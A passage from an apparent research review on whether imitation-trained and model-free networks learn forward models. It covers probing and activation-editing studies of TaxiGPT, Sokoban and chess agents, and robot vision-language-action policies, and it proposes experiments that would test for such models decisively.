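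Researchers identified a direction in the network's activations for each intersection. They then inserted the direction for one intersection, supplied a turn, and measured which other intersection's signal grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The experiment is almost a direct test of a forward model, because the researchers chose both the state and the action. Linear probes trained to predict the next intersection were right in 89.2% of cases at intersections left out of their training.

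The impossible streets came mainly from errors in the network's representation of the taxi's position. The network encodes 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their signals overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at this one. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A network can therefore make illegal turns even if it has learned a good model of the streets. The results also qualify Vafa and colleagues' finding about grouping. TaxiGPT gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns, but the codes remain distinguishable, and their similarity makes many position errors harmless.

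The training data made a large difference. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode 99.6% of intersections from TaxiGPT, which was trained on random walks, but only 17.1% from a network of the same size trained on slightly noisy shortest paths. Their probes found the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases for TaxiGPT and 12.2% for the shortest-path network. The shortest-path network did encode the direction of the destination, and editing this encoding steered the taxi. The difference between the two networks agrees with Ghosh's finding that random actions make demonstrations more informative about dynamics, and here both networks were trained only to imitate. Robot demonstrations resemble shortest paths much more than random walks, because demonstrators try to finish the task without detours.

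### Blind agents and sighted ones

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learned to walk to given coordinates in simulated houses from rewards for getting closer and for arriving. The agents had no camera or touch sensor, only the goal and their own position and heading. They reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, but agents without memory almost never did.

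To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a journey into a second agent trained to use such memories. The second agent then made the same journey and scored 85.0% for path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first, because it left out detours and cut across spaces the first had never entered. A decoder could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan's overlap with the true one averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when an untrained network had recorded the same route.

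The transplant shows that the first agent's memory holds spatial information another agent can use, but it doesn't show that the first agent used it as a map. The first agent did depend on its long memory, since its performance improved with memory length up to about 1,000 past steps.

The agent's memory also recorded some effects of actions. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, although the agent received no collision signal. The agent could infer collisions when a forward command produced less movement than usual. This requires some expectation of what "forward" normally does, but a simple rule, such as "no movement means a wall", might be enough. Predictions of the agent's future position beat chance ten steps ahead but not over long distances, partly because the agent's wrong turns could not be predicted from its memory.

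Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they looked for floor plans in the memory of an agent with a depth camera. Overlap with the real floor plans was slightly lower for the trained agent (40.1%) than for an untrained one (42.9%), though another measure of accuracy favored the trained agent. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task rules out easier solutions. Even blind agents took an easier solution when they were trained in a single house with fixed coordinates. They memorized the shortest paths there and failed completely in new houses.

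Most cloned robot policies are like the sighted agent. After a push, the next image shows where the block went, so the policy doesn't have to work it out from the command. Othello-GPT had to compute the effects of moves because its input didn't show the board. Training on a robot task would similarly favor computing the effects of actions if the block were often hidden, provided the policy had enough memory to track it.

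### Plans on a visible board

An agent that can see the full state doesn't need to reconstruct what its past actions did, but it may still benefit from anticipating what future actions will do. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies DRC, a network that learned the game by *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which no component is explicitly trained to predict the next state. The network takes the whole board as input, has memory, and repeats its computation three times before each move.

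Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a longer route sometimes replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked. The decoded routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

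They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with these vectors and with random ones.

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
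|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The encoded routes clearly affect what the agent does, but it is less clear that they are predictions. "The agent will push a box right from this square" describes an intention as much as an effect. It is also a closed-loop prediction, because the probes were trained on the agent's usual behavior. Editing a route might change where the agent intends to push the box without changing any information about how boxes move.

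In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another DRC network. Some of its channels (grids of activations, one value per square) each store future moves in one direction. The weights between these channels extend a route by one square at a time. For example, if a box is to go right from one square, they activate "right" on the next square, where the box will be. The network has separate weights for each direction and for turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a route and then travel back along it, which lets an alternative emerge.

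Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. The weights apply to any route the network represents, including those the agent never takes, so they do more than closed-loop prediction. The network relies on the routes these weights build. Clearing the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had similar channels and weights.

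This is the best evidence so far that a network can learn a forward model and use it to choose actions without being trained to predict the next state. But the conditions were favorable. The rule for pushing a box is the same on every square, the network's layout matches the board, and the agent loses reward if it fails to predict a dead end. A cloned policy gets no such penalty and has to learn from demonstrations in which the demonstrator has already avoided the dead ends.

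### Imitating a program that searches

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It receives the board and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. It was trained by supervised learning to match these probabilities to how often a search using an earlier network had explored each move. This is close to behavior cloning from an expert that looks ahead, although the network also learned to predict who would win.

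Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network must output only the knight move, but if it finds that move by looking ahead, information about the rook's later move should also be important.

They tested this by replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing them on the third move's destination square reduced the odds of the correct first move by about as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the first move's destination. They also blocked connections that carry information from the third move's destination to the squares the piece could reach from there. This kept the network from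 working out what the rook would do on h4, and in 60% of the longer puzzles it reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of at least 4.5. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

The blocking experiment is especially informative because it changes only how the network processes a future move, while the board stays the same. It shows that a network that sees the current state and learned largely by imitation uses a prediction of that move. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions and followed a single line of play, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead or whether it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead,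 though this depends heavily on the position.

A prediction can also influence a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the network finally chose another. The same tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions, but its result was outweighed by a learned shift in the last layers towards safer moves and away from sacrifices. When the researchers counteracted this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

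The chess results therefore show that imitation can produce a policy that looks ahead. Whether it does so in robots depends on whether simpler rules would also reproduce the expert's choices. In hard chess positions, rules of thumb often fail because changing one piece can change the best move, but in the block task, the rule "push from the side facing away from the target" reproduces nearly every demonstration.

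### Whether editing experiments are circular

Much of this evidence comes from editing a representation and finding that the behavior changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that such arguments risk circularity. The researcher expects the network to act appropriately in whatever world the edit describes. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that acts appropriately under enough changes must already have a causal model, so assuming that the network will respond consistently to edits is close to assuming that it has one.

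One reply is that these researchers measured consistency and did not have to assume it. After an edit, Othello-GPT could have kept predicting moves for the original board or made meaningless predictions. If consistent responses imply a model, observing them is good evidence for one. The argument could still be circular if researchers tried many edits and counted only those that worked as hoped. Beckmann and colleagues did search for the best layer and strength for one of their edits, which moved TaxiGPT's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. But they then applied the same settings to 24,877 scenes covering 4,202 intersections, and for 94.0% of the intersections the network chose the correct turn in more than half of the scenes. In a smaller test, random edits of the same kind worked 8.0% of the time. Another reply is that the Sokoban weights show directly that a push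 moves a box by one square, and researchers can read them without assuming anything about how the agent responds to edits.

A bigger limitation is that the Othello edits alter the network's encoding of the present board, and this kind of edit can work even on a network with no forward model. Suppose a robot policy encodes the block's position and looks up the right push in a table. Editing the encoded position would change the push as expected, though the policy predicts nothing. To test whether a robot policy uses a forward model, an experiment has to edit the policy's prediction of a push's result, which a probe must find first.

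## Probes of robot policies for predictions of the future

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) searched OpenVLA, a robot policy trained by behavior cloning, for predictions of the future and concluded that the policy has an internal world model. OpenVLA never tried out actions for reward, but the paper describes it as a product of reinforcement learning, on the view that behavior cloning is a special case of reinforcement learning.

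### Forecasting the scene from OpenVLA's activations

Molinari and colleagues used 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each suite, with 66,931 steps in total. At each step t, they averaged the encodings of all the patches of the camera image into one list of numbers, the scene embedding e(t). Their probes had to predict how this embedding would change over the next K steps:

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

They chose the change in the embedding as the target because consecutive images look so alike that a probe could predict the next embedding well by copying the current one. They trained linear probes and small neural networks on the activations of four layers. The table gives the best R² on test data for each suite. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average change.

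| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The baseline probes received only the scene embedding. The best probe with access to activations beat the best baseline probe in all 16 combinations of suite and horizon, and in most of them the confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparison somewhat favors the activations, because the best probe with access to them was chosen from many probes across four layers, while the best baseline probe was chosen from only two. Of the 16 winning probes, 12 received the scene embedding as well as the activations. The result therefore shows that the activations add predictive information to the embedding, or at least make that information easier to extract.

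Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the targets at random to see how well a probe could do by chance. They tested only the 123 of their 128 probes that had a positive R², and all 123 passed. This rules out chance but gives little evidence about what information the probes used. Robots usually reach for an object early in an episode and carry it later, so a probe that used only the task and the elapsed time would probably have passed too.

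The comparison across training stages fits their conclusion less well. In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the embedding sometimes predicted the future better than the activations did. In the final model the activations always did better, which Molinari and colleagues take as a sign that a world model emerges with more pretraining. But the activations' advantage shrank in versions trained further on LIBERO, as policies usually are before they are tested on its tasks. If the probes had found a model that makes the policy competent, one would expect the advantage to grow.

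### What the probe can work out for itself

A probe that predicts the next scene may have found a prediction in the network or calculated one from other information there. Suppose a block always starts in the middle of a table, and an instruction tells the robot to push it left or right. The policy turns the instruction into a command a, which is −1 for left and +1 for right, and computes nothing else. Each push moves the block one square, so its position changes by a.

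A probe given only the starting image has an R² of 0, because the image is always the same. A probe on the activations has an R² of 1, because it can predict the outcome by giving the command a weight of 1. The activation probe beats the image baseline and would pass any permutation test, yet the policy contains no forward model. This can be confirmed by running the same policy on a stickier table, where each push moves the block half a square. A new probe trained there also has an R² of 1, but with a weight of 0.5. The policy is the same on both tables, so the information about how far the block slides must be in the probe.

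Something similar could explain why OpenVLA's activations beat the scene embedding. The embedding describes only the image, while the network also receives an instruction and computes a command. In the Goal suite, where policies nearly always fail with an empty prompt, the image alone often doesn't show which object the robot is about to move.

The example still has one feature that real recordings often lack, which is that the robot takes both actions in the same scene. Suppose instead that the block starts one square to the left of its target (x = −1) or one square to the right (x = +1), and that the policy always pushes it towards the target, so that a = −x. A linear probe predicts the block's movement as

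Δx = w₁·x + w₂·a

In the recordings, Δx equals both a and −x, so any weights with w₂ − w₁ = 1 fit perfectly. The probes' predictions differ only for pushes that the policy never makes, such as a push to the left when the block is already left of the target, where the true change would be −1.

| w₁ | w₂ | R² on recordings | Forecast for the untried push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
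| −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last probe does not use the command, so it predicts that the block will move right even if the robot pushes it left. Molinari and colleagues fitted their linear probes with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, but that penalty would not help here, because the sum is 1 in all three rows.

Molinari and colleagues' mathematical analysis concerns closed-loop prediction. They model the embeddings as a system e(t + 1) = F(e(t)), in which the policy's choice of action is part of F and can't vary separately. They then prove that a linear readout can predict the embedding K steps ahead from enough features of the present embedding, provided the features are sufficiently rich. The proof doesn't require the features to come from a network that has learned any dynamics, so the theorem explains why a probe might succeed but doesn't support the conclusion that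 the policy has a world model. They also note that, for data of this kind, the predictions of model-based and model-free methods coincide in the limit.

R² is higher at longer horizons, which also suggests closed-loop prediction. Molinari and colleagues attribute this to noise, which dominates the change between neighboring frames. But OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so the change over 30 steps depends on 29 actions it has yet to choose. A probe can predict that change only because the robot usually continues in a familiar way. The one-step scores, between 0.09 and 0.18, are the most relevant to whether OpenVLA predicts the effect of its chosen action.

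*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a test with the same weakness. It would train a predictive world model on the embeddings from a VLA's vision encoder and treat success as a sign that VLAs carry an implicit, usable model of dynamics. But the world model would learn dynamics from its training data, so success would show only that the embeddings contain enough information about scenes to make prediction possible.

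### Knowing that a task is going well

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for a different kind of information about the future. They collected 1,400 successful and failed runs on LIBERO-Goal, 311,719 frames in all, and trained linear probes to predict a score for each frame. In a successful run of T steps, the frame at step t has the score

v = 0.99^(T − 1 − t)

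The last frame scores 1, and a frame 50 steps earlier scores about 0.61. Every frame of a failed run scores 0.

| Features given to the probe | R² on familiar tasks | R² on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the episode | 0.03 | 0.03 |

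DINOv2 and CLIP, general-purpose image encoders that were not trained to control robots, do nearly as well as the VLAs. Most of the signal is therefore available from a good description of the image, without learning to imitate actions, though the policies may have added a little. Performance on unfamiliar tasks varied greatly between benchmarks. On RobotWin, a probe on π0.5's vision features had an R² of 0.87 for familiar tasks and −0.85 for unfamiliar ones, which is much worse than guessing the average.

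Zhang and colleagues took more care than Molinari and colleagues to exclude shortcuts. They paired frames from the same task and the same time step whose scores differed by at least 0.2. A probe on π0.5 ranked the better frame higher in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, so it can't have relied on the task or the elapsed time alone. But it could still have relied on what had already happened. If the robot has grasped the bottle in one frame and knocked it over in the other, the better frame is obvious without any knowledge of what the next command will do.

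Knowing that a task is going well is different from knowing the effects of actions because it averages over the actions the policy usually takes. If Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a in state s, the overall chance is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Suppose a policy pushes right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time. On one table, pushing right succeeds 80% of the time and pushing left never does, so V, the policy's overall chance of success, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. On another table, pushing right succeeds 70% of the time and pushing left 90%, so V is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. A perfect probe for V would output 0.72 for both tables, even though pushing right is better on the first and pushing left is better on the second. Even a perfect probe for Q would output only the chance of success for a given action, not where the block goes.

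Zhang and colleagues then used their probe to choose actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 action chunks, and a program kept the first five actions of each as a candidate. For each candidate, the program reset the simulator to the current state, carried out the actions, and applied the probe to the resulting scene. It then executed the candidate the probe rated best. The table compares this method with executing π0.5's default chunk and with picking one of the 16 candidates at random.

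| Task | Default | Random candidate | Guided choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The simulator is the forward model in this procedure because it computes what each candidate does, while the probe only evaluates the result. The selection rule also used the simulator's reward and gave preference to any candidate that completed the task during the trial. The comparison didn't include a version with these signals but no probe, so it's unclear how much the probe contributed. The method was also slow, taking 482 seconds per episode on the plate task, compared with 22 for the default.

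The probe did not consistently track the instructed goal either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the instruction but kept the image, the original instruction received the higher score in only 53.7% of pairs. The figure was 37.1% with another layer and 45.5% with another training seed. If the probe reliably estimated the chance of completing the instructed task, its score should usually fall when the instruction no longer matches what the robot has been doing.

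A monitor can also use a policy's activations to predict failure even if they contain no forecast. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the best warning sign in π0.5 was the confidence of a probe trained to read the direction of the robot's action. The probe may be less confident because the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

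### Probes that control for the action, and tests that change the object

In *AdaPolicy*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict where the task's main object would be, in image pixels, at several later times. They compared probing the state information that enters the policies' flow-matching action heads with probing the heads' updated version of it. These heads usually receive a noisy copy of the recorded action chunk, and a probe can score well by reading the recorded action, so they gave the heads pure noise instead.

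| Training | Block-stacking task, before the head | After | Ten other tasks, before the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning, 8 actions per chunk | 16.4 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary cloning, 16 actions per chunk | 15.3 | 14.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| AdaPolicy | 10.2 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary policy, the head hardly improved the forecast. Its output state was almost a copy of its input, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means exactly the same direction). This is weak evidence against a forward model, because ordinary cloning never uses that output. The parts of the head that produce the actions could still contain a prediction.

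AdaPolicy differs by also requiring the head's output state to support a prediction of the demonstrator's next chunk. Its training targets are still only actions, so it shows that imitation over a longer period can make an object's future position easier to decode, at least on the stacking task. The improvement was small on the other tasks. Because pure noise contains no information about an action, each scene has only one forecast, and the experiment can't show whether a different action would change it.

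*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a method for changing one of a policy's inputs at a time. The method reruns the policy at a recorded moment with a different instruction but the same images, robot state and random starting noise, so any difference in the actions must come from the instruction. But the robot never carries out the new actions, and the method examines only the commands the network outputs, so it doesn't test what the network predicts those commands will do.

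In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) changed the objects instead. Mass matters to any forward model of lifting, because the same force accelerates a heavy object less. Xu trained probes on seven VLAs to predict which of two objects is heavier. Probes that used the activations for the object's name were on average 19 percentage points more accurate than chance on objects held out from training. Xu then made a container heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks, indicated in either the instruction or the image that it was full, and ran six policies on these tasks. A carton of milk, for example, went from 32 to 309 grams.

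Xu compared the ten actions after each grasp to see whether the policies lifted the heavier object differently. Xu divided the average difference between actions in the two conditions by the average difference between repeated runs of the same condition, so a ratio of 1 means that the heavier object made no more difference than repeating a run. When the image showed the contents, the ratios for vertical movement were 0.98 for π0 and SmolVLA, 1.03 for OpenVLA and 1.07 for π0.5. π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs discrete tokens, had a ratio of 1.33, but it lifted the heavier object faster, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whenever the instruction's wording changed, even if the new wording called the container empty.

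The policies thus had some information about mass but mostly did not use it to adjust their lifting. However, Xu probed for mass before the policies' LIBERO training and tested lifting after it. That training probably did little to teach them to use information about contents, because LIBERO assigns every object the same density. A policy could also have a forward model that predicts movement from size and ignores contents. Still, every policy succeeded less often when a visibly full container was heavier, with π0.5 falling from 90% to 77%, so lifting everything in the same way reduced success.

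*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses linear probes to find features chosen in advance, then edits the activations to steer π0.5 and OpenVLA. According to Xu, the features include the rotation of the robot's hand and how far its gripper is open. Editing these features can show that a policy uses them, but they describe the robot itself, not what its action will do to an object.

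### Designing a decisive probe

None of these experiments compared a policy's forecasts for different actions in the same scene. Recordings of experts pair each action only with the future that followed it, as *World-Calibrated Proposal-to-Action Flow for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says of its own training data. But the simulator procedure that Zhang and colleagues used would supply the outcomes of actions the expert didn't take. A researcher could return the simulator to the same state many times, carry out a different action each time, including actions the policy would never choose, and record where the block goes.

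The researcher would also have to present each action to the policy. A flow-matching head takes a draft action chunk as input, so the researcher could insert any chunk with a little noise added. In a policy like OpenVLA, the researcher could replace its generated action tokens and continue from there. *CAPE* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a model trained to predict. Given one image and several hand-written movements along different axes, the model produces different future scenes that fit the movements.

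The score should then measure only differences between actions. For each action tried from a state, let d be its outcome minus the average outcome of all the actions tried from that state, and let d̂ be the same difference for the probe's forecasts. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²

A closed-loop predictor makes the same forecast whatever the action, so d̂ and the score are always 0. In the example with the block on either side of its target, the three probes that predicted the recordings perfectly would score 1, 0.75 and 0.

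A high score would not be enough to show that the policy predicts the future, because the probe with a score of 1 multiplies the command by a weight that the probe itself learned. Comparing a probe on the activations with one that receives the image, the instruction and the action directly would help only up to a point. The network computes its activations from these inputs, so the activations can't contain more information about the outcome than the inputs do, and a powerful enough probe on the inputs would always do as well as one on the activations.

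It would be better to use a probe that has never learned any dynamics. The researcher could train a probe to decode a block's position using only scenes in which nothing moves, and then freeze it. If the policy received a leftward push as its draft action and the probe's output shifted to where that push would send the block, the shift could not have come from the probe. Beckmann and colleagues' test of TaxiGPT worked similarly, with one signal for each intersection. However, this probe would miss future positions if the policy encoded them differently from present ones.

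Another control would be to record the same pushes in a simulator with twice the friction and train a second probe to predict those outcomes from the same policy's activations. If the probes calculate the outcomes themselves, both should do about equally well. If the policy has learned how far blocks normally slide, the first probe should do better. For the comparison to be fair, the outcomes at the two friction levels would have to be equally hard to predict from the inputs.

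Like Jordan and Jacobs's predictor, a network trained to predict the future from actions can sometimes match its targets without using the actions, as *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out. Both training and testing therefore need varied actions. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which studies much simpler agents, tests its probes both on the agent's own behavior and on random play. It also adjusts for the accuracy a probe could get by always guessing the most common state. If that state occurs 80% of the time, a probe that is 90% accurate has achieved only half of the possible improvement over guessing.

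To show that the policy uses a forecast, the researcher would have to edit the forecast and check whether the action changes, as in the Othello-GPT experiments. This test can also mislead, as the block example shows. The probe with weights 0 and 1 reads its "forecast" from the command alone, so editing the forecast would change the command directly, and the action would respond as expected even though the policy had predicted nothing. The researcher should therefore first remove any part of the edit that alters the encoding of the present scene or the intended action, which in the block example would leave nothing to edit.

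If something did remain, the researcher could take a scene in which the policy was about to make a safe push and edit the forecast to show the block falling off the table. A policy that used the forecast should switch to a different push far more often than it does after random edits of the same size. Editing the forecast of a dangerous push to look safe should make the policy more likely to choose that push.

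## Comparisons with policies trained to predict, and the limits of task success

Until someone compares a policy's forecasts for different actions in the same scene, developers can look for missing knowledge indirectly by training one policy with ordinary cloning and a similar one that also learns to predict the future. If the second policy performs better, the first may have lacked whatever the extra training supplied.

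### Adding a prediction objective

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, made this comparison under controlled conditions. Their plain policy combined Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model without robot pretraining, with a flow-matching action head. The predicting policies learned from the same demonstrations with an additional loss term:

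L = L_action + 0.1 · (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

Here z is a fixed image encoder's output for the recorded camera images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps later, and ẑ is the network's prediction of z.

They added prediction in four ways. In the alignment version, a small extra network predicts z from the policy's visual activations. The developer discards this network after training, so the finished policy is as small and fast as the plain one. The query version adds 16 learned inputs that gather information for the prediction, and the action head reads them too. The parallel version has a second network that gradually turns an encoding of the current image into a forecast, while the action head reads that network's intermediate layers. In the external version, a separate predictor completes the forecast and passes it to the action head. The table gives success rates in percent. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark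 for two-armed robots, and in DOMINO the objects move.

| Test | Plain | Alignment | Query | Parallel | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.7 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered tasks) | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| RoboTwin, short tasks | 53.4 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| RoboTwin, long tasks | 30.7 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| RoboTwin, randomized scenes | 12.7 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
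| DOMINO | 10.6 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| LIBERO, a quarter of the data | 84.9 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 86.1 | 87.7 |

On four real-world tasks, average success rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%.

The LIBERO-Plus results suggest that training policies to predict helped mainly by improving their image features, although the large gains on long tasks are also what one would expect if the plain policy lacked foresight. With the parallel version, success rose by 11.5 points for new camera viewpoints and 7.0 for image noise, but by only 2.1 for unfamiliar starting poses of the arm, where knowing what commands do to the arm should have helped most. The other three versions did slightly to moderately worse than the plain policy on starting poses.

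Ma and colleagues separated some of the possible causes. Adding the parallel network without training it to predict anything raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 71.8% to 73.6%. Training it to reproduce the encoding of the current image gave 74.0%, and training it on future images gave 76.2%. So only half of the 4.4-point gain came from predicting future images rather than reproducing the current one. The exact size of this 2.2-point difference is uncertain, because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between training runs.

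Even those 2.2 points need not reflect knowledge of what actions do. The predictors never receive the robot's chosen action. They forecast what comes next in the demonstrations, which is closed-loop prediction. The future images also show where the demonstrator went after the action chunk ended, because on LIBERO a chunk covers 8 steps and the images extend to 16. They make the training signal much denser too, since ordinary cloning has eight commands to match per example and the prediction loss adds 256 encodings of image patches. Perfect cloning and perfect predict-then-act imitation would behave identically, so gains like these must come from learning more from limited data or with a limited network.

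A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. When Ma and colleagues added prediction to π0.5, average success on RoboTwin in ordinary scenes rose from 69.1% to 71.3% with the parallel version and 71.7% with the external one, but fell to 68.7% with queries and 63.6% with alignment. Robot pretraining may already have taught π0.5 to anticipate, but the alignment loss also seems to have damaged its pretrained features, since reducing the weight of that loss from 0.1 to 0.01 raised success to 67.8%. Such damage could have hidden a benefit from prediction. π0.5 also differs from the Qwen base policy in size, image encoder and action head. Some tasks may not need foresight at all. In randomized scenes, all four versions improved on the plain Qwen policy in long tasks, but three did slightly worse in short ones.

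### Imagining the future while acting

A policy can benefit from learning to predict without making a forecast when it acts. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) built a policy on a pretrained video generator and trained it to predict both actions and future video. The policy averaged 91.8% on RoboTwin without generating video at run time. Versions that generated video alongside or before the actions did no better, at 90.6% and 91.3%. Leaving video prediction out of training lowered the average to 83.8%. Yuan and colleagues infer that video prediction helps mainly by improving the network's representations.

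Comparisons between separately developed systems are harder to interpret. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero, which predicts video and actions together, generalized more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments. But DreamZero started from a pretrained video model, so it had also learned from data that the VLAs never had. Differences in data can matter as much as the objective. In results Yuan and colleagues list, a similar system called Motus scored 87.8% with robot pretraining and 77.3% without it. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that world action models were more robust than VLAs to various changes. But in Ma and colleagues' comparison, Fast-WAM scored 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus, well below their plain policy.

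*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) provides more telling evidence. A VLA proposed eight actions at a time, and a learned world model predicted their results and chose among them, which raised success from 65% to 77%. An untrained predictor with the same subgoals and scoring rule did worse than the VLA alone, so the improvement required learned dynamics. If the VLA had already been using an accurate forward model to pick the best of its own proposals, the external one would have had little to add. The VLA might still have contained predictions that it did not use, since cloning trains a policy to choose each action as often as the demonstrators did, not to choose the best one. The external model also could not make up for bad proposals, and success stayed near zero with new objects or motions.

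### What the robot moves, and what its features encode

Two policies with the same success rate may perform a task very differently. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared three VLAs with four world-action models, a term they extend to policies that predict a future only during training. They measured how far the target object moved towards its goal and how far the robot dragged other objects. They also trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained on hand-checked examples then labeled each feature as memorized (tied to particular episodes or objects), reactive (about the present scene) or predictive.

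| Policy | When it predicts | Success on LIBERO | Target's progress | Path of other objects | Predictive features | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | With the action | 98.0% | 0.166 | 0.017 | 2.7% | 0.96 s |
| LingBot-VA | Before the action | 98.0% | 0.199 | 0.174 | 17.0% | 4.70 s |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 97.1% | 0.162 | 0.036 | 13.2% | 1.59 s |
| Fast-WAM | In training only | 95.3% | 0.127 | 0.673 | 4.0% | 1.42 s |
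| π0.5 | Never | 96.6% | 0.128 | 0.687 | 1.2% | 0.10 s |
| X-VLA | Never | 95.8% | 0.119 | 0.736 | 0.3% | 0.33 s |
| π0 | Never | 66.9% | 0.074 | 0.814 | 0.8% | 0.19 s |

The feature shares are for activations that encode the current image, which all seven policies have. Unsurprisingly, 53.2% of features counted as predictive in the separate part of LingBot-VA that predicts the future.

Three of the world-action models disturbed other objects much less than the VLAs did. But Fast-WAM scored almost the same as π0.5 on both object measures, so training to predict doesn't reliably produce this difference. LingBot-VA's figures come only from the ten long tasks, so they are hard to compare with the rest. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, not causal.

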